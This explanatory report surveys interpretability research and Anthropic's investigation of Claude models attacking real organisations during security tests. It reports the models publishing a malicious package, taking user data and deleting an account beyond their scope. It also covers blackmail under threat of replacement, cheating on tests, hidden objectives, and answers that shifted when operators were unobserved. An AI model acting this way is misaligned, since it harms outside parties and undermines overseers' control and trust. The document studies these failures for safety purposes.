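An Anthropic study is closer to ordinary incidents because it used a model already in service. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text, which left one direction,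 or vector, per emotion.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. The "desperate" vector was active when a user described eighteen months of unemployment and an eviction notice without using the word. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the vectors' activity shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The researchers compared reading with steering most thoroughly in a test of preferences. Claude chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from formatting data to helping someone defraud the elderly, and each activity received an Elo score, a rating based on these choices. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (r = −0.74). To test whether the vectors also influenced Claude's choices, the researchers steered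 half of the activities and left the rest alone. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85), so in this case reading the vectors gave a good indication of their causal effects.

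The same approach worked for failures. The "desperate" vector rose when Claude was under pressure, such as when it was threatened with replacement or kept failing a coding task, and steering towards the vector made blackmail and cheating more likely. This connects failures that look unrelated in the transcripts, and it gives engineers a reason to check how an agent behaves under kinds of pressure that have not yet caused an incident. The finding is also compatible with Kutasov's explanation of where the disposition to blackmail came from.

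Raising the vector artificially shows that it can produce blackmail, but not how much of the blackmail in unsteered runs depends on it. Researchers can estimate that from how far the rate falls when they remove the vector at its natural strength. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these "functional emotions" may work very differently from human ones and do not imply that the model feels anything. The evidence for the finding is the steering experiments, not the familiar idea that desperate people do reckless things.

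### Readings that are not there

Natural-language autoencoders can produce descriptions that contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims were common and that further training did not make them rarer. They recommend trusting broad themes over details, and giving more weight to a claim that recurs across several neighbouring tokens. Both rules come from claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. Applying them to claims about the model's plans, which can't be checked this way, assumes that the same rules hold there.

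A reading can also miss something that is present. In one model trained to exploit known flaws in its grading, those flaws appeared in readings from an autoencoder attached just before the middle layer. They did not appear in readings from another attached two thirds of the way through, though the particular habits that resulted often did. So an investigator who finds no sign of a motive at one layer can't rule it out.

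Some false readings can be filtered out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The new version discards groups of activations that give poor readings, then removes spurious words from the result. This cleaning would make any tool's output look more sensible, so it needs testing on problems where researchers know which intermediate steps the model must have taken. The new version found such steps more reliably than the old one.

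Sparse autoencoders have failed a basic sanity check. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. By a standard automated measure, the features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A feature that responds to recognisable text may therefore reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model has learned. This is a serious objection to explanations based only on what a feature responds to. It is a weaker objection to the toxic persona feature, which Wang and colleagues selected because it changed what the model did.

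### Interventions that mislead

Ablation, which means removing part of a model to see what changes, can miss a real cause of a failure. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they removed one layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. They called this the hydra effect. Because of it, a single ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the removed component played no part in the failure. Researchers can also remove several components together, or measure a component's direct contribution before the later layers respond.

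Steering with a large vector may put a model in a state that no real text could produce, whereas editing a prompt never does. Behaviour in such a state might never occur in use. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of their steering so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This excludes the crudest cases, but a model can still write fluently in an unnatural state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similar trouble when they edited a description of a half-written poem to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and sometimes produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

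Steering with a random vector of the same strength is a useful control because it shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 nearly always answered with an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the description of one activation so that even numbers were penalised, turned the edit into a vector and added it at a single token. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, while a random vector had a smaller effect. Since the edit did not present odd numbers as the right answer, it probably changed how the model represented the reward and not just which words it favoured.

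### More than one explanation that fits

Even after a successful intervention, several explanations may remain possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits (sets of connected components) could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Larger models can have even more competing explanations, and nobody can list them all. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the one we have lets us predict and control the behaviour. That standard is reasonable for preventing failures, but less satisfactory for deciding whether a deletion by an agent was a misunderstanding or sabotage.

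Researchers also disagree about which parts to build explanations from. Cammarata argues that the field wrongly concluded from the cat-and-car neuron that neurons were hopelessly tangled, when much of the trouble came from the design of one old image model. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If neurons and autoencoder features both control a behaviour, success at controlling it doesn't show which of them is better for building explanations.

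Wang and colleagues think harmful training causes emergent misalignment by strengthening a bad character, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it does so by damaging the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. Adding a villain's feature to a healthy model would produce villainous answers on either account. The paper suggests a test that could distinguish the two, though so far it is only a proposal. Researchers would repeat the harmful training while forcing the model to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the assistant still turned bad while the other characters stayed intact, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

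The persona features might also merely describe a model that is already misaligned, rather than cause the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before any harmful training, then intervenes on them and compares the results with interventions on the same number of random directions. This design is better because it shows that the directions came before the misalignment, just as Doll and Hill wanted to know that smoking came before cancer.

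### Narrower aims

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in response to these difficulties and to its developers' more urgent needs. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve, but that turning activations into text is proving tractable. The team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team could measure progress.

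One reason to use interpretability tools is that behavioural evidence may be getting worse. Lindsey cites the decline in what Claude Mythos 5.2 writes out, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Lindsey argues that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision, and considers both natural questions for interpretability. Re-running an edited transcript can often answer the second question without access to internals. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

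## Do interpretability tools explain failures better than behaviour alone?

Researchers can judge an explanation of a model's behaviour by how well it predicts what the model will do when the situation changes, as Aditya and Gerson suggested. They need a test like this because nobody can look up the behaviour's true cause. An explanation that doesn't help anyone make such predictions is of little use for preventing failures, however much detail it gives about activations. The same test works for explanations drawn from transcripts and from a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues applied it in August 2026, using a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

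### How CHIVE explains odd behaviour

CHIVE finds unexpected behaviour and tests explanations for it in four steps.

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. It answers each one 30 times.
2. **Screen.** Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
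3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes. It does this about 10 to 15 times for each behaviour, and tests rival explanations as well as the likeliest one.
4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, checks whether each edit changed what it was supposed to change and whether the results support the explanation.

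Each investigation costs about $2 in Opus fees. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically by treating "max" as the upper limit. The agent tried several edits. When it renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

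| Change to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| The function appears without the rest of the program | 93% |
| A comment explains what the two parameters do | 73% |
| The parameters are called "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The user asks Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Only "max" has a new name | 17% |
| Only "min" has a new name | 7% |
| The parameters are called "a" and "b" | 3% |

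CHIVE showed, without looking inside Gemma, that the two names caused many errors only in combination, like the match and the gas leak in Rothman's model. It also showed that the surrounding program made no clear difference.

Testing behaviour can also reveal causes that a model's written reasoning leaves out. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

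### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test for interpretability tools. Each question included a behaviour, an edit and a claim that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had chosen to test those edits. The researchers removed claims with vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once or results that did not repeat, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

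A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Its input was either the transcript alone or the transcript plus up to five readings from one tool. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The scores below are AUROCs (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

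| What the predictor saw | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The readings changed Opus's verdict on roughly a tenth of claims, usually towards saying that the edit would make no difference. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

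The researchers looked for a setting in which the tools would help. They varied the number of readings, restored the claims they had filtered out, and repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. None of these changes helped. Across the settings they varied for Opus, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Bias against the tools or inexperience with them is unlikely to explain this result, because all four researchers had helped develop activation oracles and three had also worked on the natural-language autoencoder.

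The most likely reason is that the readings described the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour but rarely connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the causal link for only three (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what a reader could infer from the transcript. Opus therefore had to guess at causes from which concepts appeared near the behaviour, and such observational associations can mislead.

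One such guess was wrong. A user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped doing so when the investigating agent changed that default. Opus had leaned towards this explanation before it saw the readings. They mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity.

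Records of earlier experiments were more useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and it learned to predict the effect of new edits about as well as Opus could from the transcript. A Llama model trained on the same amount of data about Qwen did equally well, so Qwen was apparently not relying on introspection. Training Qwen to explain its behaviour in its own words worked less well. Its explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they made strong predictors less accurate.

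Defenders of interpretability tools often say the tools are mainly useful for suggesting ideas that investigators can test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had done this, including the English prompts that Claude answered in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least six times out of ten. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have made the guessing easier. Still, if a model can propose the right cause this readily, the harder job is deciding which proposal is correct, and investigators can do that with a re-run.

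### Searching for hidden behaviour

The best results for interpretability tools come from auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw and ask others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training. Four teams with different kinds of access investigated it, and three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders and several others, so it is unclear how much the autoencoders contributed. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent that could chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

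Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, since one model is too few for comparing tools. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which made four versions for each behaviour. An agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

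| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Internals needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words already written | No | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

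The three best tools did not need access to the target model's internals. For each, an auxiliary model wrote a wide range of prompts and returned all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

Tools that used internals helped most on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time with chat alone and 46.9% of the time on average with the five tools that used internals. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Honesty steering was especially harmful because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not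 have, which misled the agent.

Sparse autoencoders clearly helped with only one model, a document-trained one that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose readings included features related to regulation and criticism of governments. Those features prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent found the same bias in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that didn't need access to the model's internals. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no tool that used internals helped with it. Having the model write the user's part did help, because the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic.

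Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent followed up with generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A better investigator might narrow this gap, so these success rates may understate what the tools can do.

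### Why implanted behaviour is easier to read

In an auditing game, the auditor looks for an unknown disposition, whereas CHIVE's predictor judges whether a particular part of the prompt was the trigger. A reading can expose a disposition by showing a concept that the conversation doesn't explain. For example, some test models have a secret word that they must not reveal, and an auditor can often find it by looking for a concept that is active as the answer begins but appears nowhere in the conversation. This strategy doesn't help with ordinary mistakes, because the trigger is already in the prompt and the hard part is telling it apart from everything else there.

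Implanted behaviour can also be unusually easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. They fed each model ordinary web text, unrelated to the training, before and after it was trained, and averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens. This change clearly reflected the subject of the training. Translated into words, it gave terms such as "cake" and "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model write passages like those in its training data.

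An agent that saw these results and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Access to internals gave a large advantage, but this may depend on how the researchers made the models. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Since every training example concerned cakes, the model could do better on them by representing cakes all the time. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training data, their agents on average no longer identified the subject.

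*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) separated how easily interpretability tools can read a behaviour from how strong the behaviour is. The researchers gave small models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They implanted each habit in several ways and adjusted the training so that the different versions showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly and 16.3% of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Habits that the researchers added during normal post-training were also usually hard to read.

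Unlike Minder and colleagues, they found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a habit. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Nobody yet knows which features of training make a behaviour readable, so a tool's score on one set of test models is a poor guide to its performance on another. Medical researchers have a similar problem, called spectrum bias, when they evaluate a diagnostic test on severely ill patients and then use it on people with mild symptoms.

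Other tests had equally mixed results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used models with implanted biases. Three tools that used internals all helped an auditing agent find biases about race, but steering made it worse at finding biases about age. Some earlier successes may also have depended less on internals than they seemed to. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that a reader with only the transcript could solve existing benchmarks for tools that describe activations in words.

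*Pando* (2026) controls for this by varying whether the test model explains itself truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every tool that used its internals. When they were misleading or absent, most of those tools still failed, but gradient-based attribution did noticeably better. It estimates how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, which is closer to an experiment than describing the activations is. If models continue to reveal less in their written reasoning, such tools may become more valuable.

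### What CHIVE left out

CHIVE tested only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that could intervene on the model would be running something close to the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Excluding them was reasonable for a test of prediction, but it meant that CHIVE didn't test the most direct way to find causes inside a model.

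*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) used interventions to study how a user's opinion sways a model's moral judgements. Adding a suggestion that the person in a story was in the wrong lowered a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%. Only 113 of 500 answers included an open acknowledgement of the suggestion in the reasoning. The researchers kept the text of each answer fixed and compared the model's predictions for every next token with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small network to reproduce the difference by editing the model's activations, which showed them where to look. When they patched activations in the original model, they found that much of the suggestion's influence passed through the words of the question and through punctuation and line breaks.

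A person reading the transcript would be unlikely to suspect the punctuation. But the researchers already knew from re-runs that the suggestion mattered, and a developer could prevent these errors just by removing the suggestion. Their explanation is also incomplete, because the trained edits closed only 47.8% of the gap between the DeepSeek model's two sets of predictions.

CHIVE's behaviours were also fairly simple. Most were things like coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories, and the test included only behaviours that one edit could change greatly. Karvonen and colleagues think that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations for tools to find. But they add that failing on simple cases is not encouraging for harder ones.

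An investigator could also answer CHIVE's questions by experiment, since anyone who can read a model's activations can normally run the model too. Activation readings matter more when no edit would settle the question. Marks, one of the study's four authors, gave two examples in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the study. A model might refrain from harming someone only because it has recognised that it is being tested, which is hard to check by experiment because it is extremely hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person. Or a model might give answers whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice, though the model itself represents them as flawed. Marks considered CHIVE a fair test and became less confident in the tools because of it, but had never expected them to be most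 useful for questions like CHIVE's.

Readings are also hardest to check in such cases. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a claim from one of Anthropic's published model assessments that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it seen the bypass as forbidden, and a reading of its activations doesn't test that. A reading taken after the model acts may also reflect what it just did rather than why. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on questions with known answers.

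Most case studies in these assessments also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added. An investigator could easily get that comparison by asking a colleague to write down an explanation before seeing any readings from the tools.

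## What did the investigation of Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents establish?

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. To find out why, it questioned the models, read their written reasoning, re-ran edited versions of the transcripts, examined activations and searched the training data. It applied most of these methods to the same few runs, so we can compare what each one added.

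### Four break-ins

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

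| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through PyPI, a public library of Python software | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded the real company's user data and, in one run, deleted an account |
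| An unreleased research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |

In three of the four cases, Claude had lost its target or failed to break into it, so getting stuck is a plausible trigger. Testing this would require a count of all the runs in which Claude got stuck with an open connection, including those where it gave up harmlessly. Anthropic has not published that count.

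### How Anthropic found the cases

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

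The review relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and it missed the fourth incident because the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic says it chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff noticed the gap in August, while they were collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The overlooked transcripts included the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

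Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Finding the four again is only modest evidence that the scan catches every such incident. A scan that missed a quarter of them would still find all four 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), and more often if its designers had those four in mind.

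### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

In July Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic also found it somewhat encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

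This account relied on the models' written reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached showed the year as 2026.

By 31 August Anthropic had changed its emphasis. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. In September Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying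 on.

The incidents also made Anthropic less confident about its models overall. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

The July and September explanations make different predictions. If a sincere belief that it was in a simulation allowed Mythos 5 to attack, then making it doubt that belief should have made it more cautious.

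### What Mythos 5 did with evidence that the internet was real

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It had attributed the evidence to the simulation for 72% of its actions and left the question out of its reasoning for the other 27%.

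The gap is large, but not all of it is bias, because the fresh copies had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. Anyone who had read it would reasonably want stronger evidence. If such a reader starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the internet is real, and each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, the odds would be about even after ten independent outputs, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In practice the outputs are not independent, since a good enough simulation could produce all of them. Still, Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

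Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had settled on its plan, it said they might in as many as 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It should have risen, because the model had seen much more evidence by then that the internet was real. It went back up to about 40% after software replaced the long transcript with a summary, which changed the model's context but not the facts.

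Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. These answers are useful because they contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. Individually, they are no more trustworthy than the statements that misled Anthropic in July.

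Anthropic tested the July explanation more directly by re-running edited transcripts. At the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it added details that made the outside systems look more obviously real. The share of re-runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%, so doubting that the target was simulated was not enough to stop it.

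A more explicit edit did change Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July explanation could still be right if the model acted on any remaining chance of a simulation until the evidence was conclusive. But the model would then have been willing to attack systems that it had just said might be real, which is what Anthropic means by recklessness.

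Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a reminder, at different distances from a harmful action, that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Re-runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Immediately before the model's next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
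| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

The reminder clearly made a difference, and Anthropic attributes the decline in its effect to momentum from the model's own activity. But a model might also give less weight to any instruction further back in the text. Putting three turns of unrelated material after the reminder would help distinguish these explanations. The original prompts lacked a scope statement. Anthropic suggested in July that a clear one would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but if its effect declined as the reminder's did, it might have had little influence on a model a thousand actions into its run.

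### Why the research model stopped, and why Opus 4.7 didn't

The July report treated the research model's decision to stop as a good sign. Anthropic later reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic then changed either the transcript or the opening words of the model's reasoning.

| Change | Re-runs in which the research model stood down |
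|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company looks fictitious | 0% |
| The reasoning opens by saying the internet is simulated | 0% |
| The reasoning opens with a neutral statement | 14% |
| The reasoning opens by saying the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral-opening control shows that inserting words at this point can raise the rate by itself, but this effect could not account for a rise to 100%. Recognising a real company therefore contributed to the original decision, although most re-runs continued despite the same evidence.

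A low rate over ten actions does not mean that the model would never have stopped. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance, then

P(stops within 100 actions) = 1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

and the probability would reach about 94% within 500 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, so that a model that carries on once usually carries on again, the figures would be much lower. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, its July report had drawn encouragement from what was probably a lucky run.

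Anthropic saw a much larger effect when it changed the instructions to let the research model end the exercise without penalty if a fault in its environment had made the task impossible. In re-runs from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. In re-runs from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Anthropic infers that the model was somewhat reluctant to attack systems that might be real. But the first result doesn't require any such reluctance, because a model with an impossible task and no other systems in view might simply end the exercise when allowed to.

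The lack of an exit was therefore probably one of several conditions that together caused this failure, which Rothman calls component causes. The Opus 4.6 incident fits this explanation. The model tried to abort its task when it lost its target, and seven more times later in the run, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from stopping.

Even with an exit, the research model would still have interpreted evidence badly. While it debated whether the internet was real, it described 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy that saw each item on its own did so for 66%. When Anthropic replayed the debate, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation. It also admitted some bias in every answer to a follow-up question, but the question included an accusation that it had explained away inconvenient results, so those admissions are weak evidence.

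Opus 4.7 had a different justification. When questioned afterwards, it said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. Anthropic tested the two beliefs separately. Without any changes, Opus 4.7 acted against the company in 69% of re-runs. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed that share, to 67%. Adding a banner that prohibited access reduced it to 23%, and the actions in those re-runs were mostly harmless reading. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

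These percentages match whole numbers of re-runs out of 48, so each version was probably re-run 48 times. On that assumption, the banner lowered the rate by 46 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 64. The registration record could have lowered the rate by as much as 21 points or raised it by as much as 17. We can be confident that authorisation affected Opus 4.7's behaviour, but less confident that further evidence of a real company made no difference.

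Anthropic has not yet studied the early version of Opus 4.6 as closely as the others, but the model never described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning, so a belief in a simulation was not necessary for this kind of failure. All four models treated whatever they could reach as part of the exercise. The prompts had set no limits, and explicit limits at the right moment stopped both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. The July report was therefore right that the test setup was a cause, but wrong to conclude that the models' own dispositions mattered much less.

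### What the activations added

If Mythos 5 knew that the internet was real while writing that it was simulated, its reasoning was dishonest as well as biased. Edited re-runs can't show whether it knew, so Anthropic examined the model's internals with natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the written reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoders gave a "this is real" signal that did not appear in the surrounding text.

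These descriptions may reflect the input more than any hidden belief. For instance, when Mythos 5 reached a real online payment page, one description mentioned that a real payment page had loaded. A model could represent the page accurately and still conclude that it was a copy made for the exercise. The 19% figure should also be compared with the rate in runs where the internet really was simulated. If similar signals were common in those runs, they would be weak evidence of what Mythos 5 knew.

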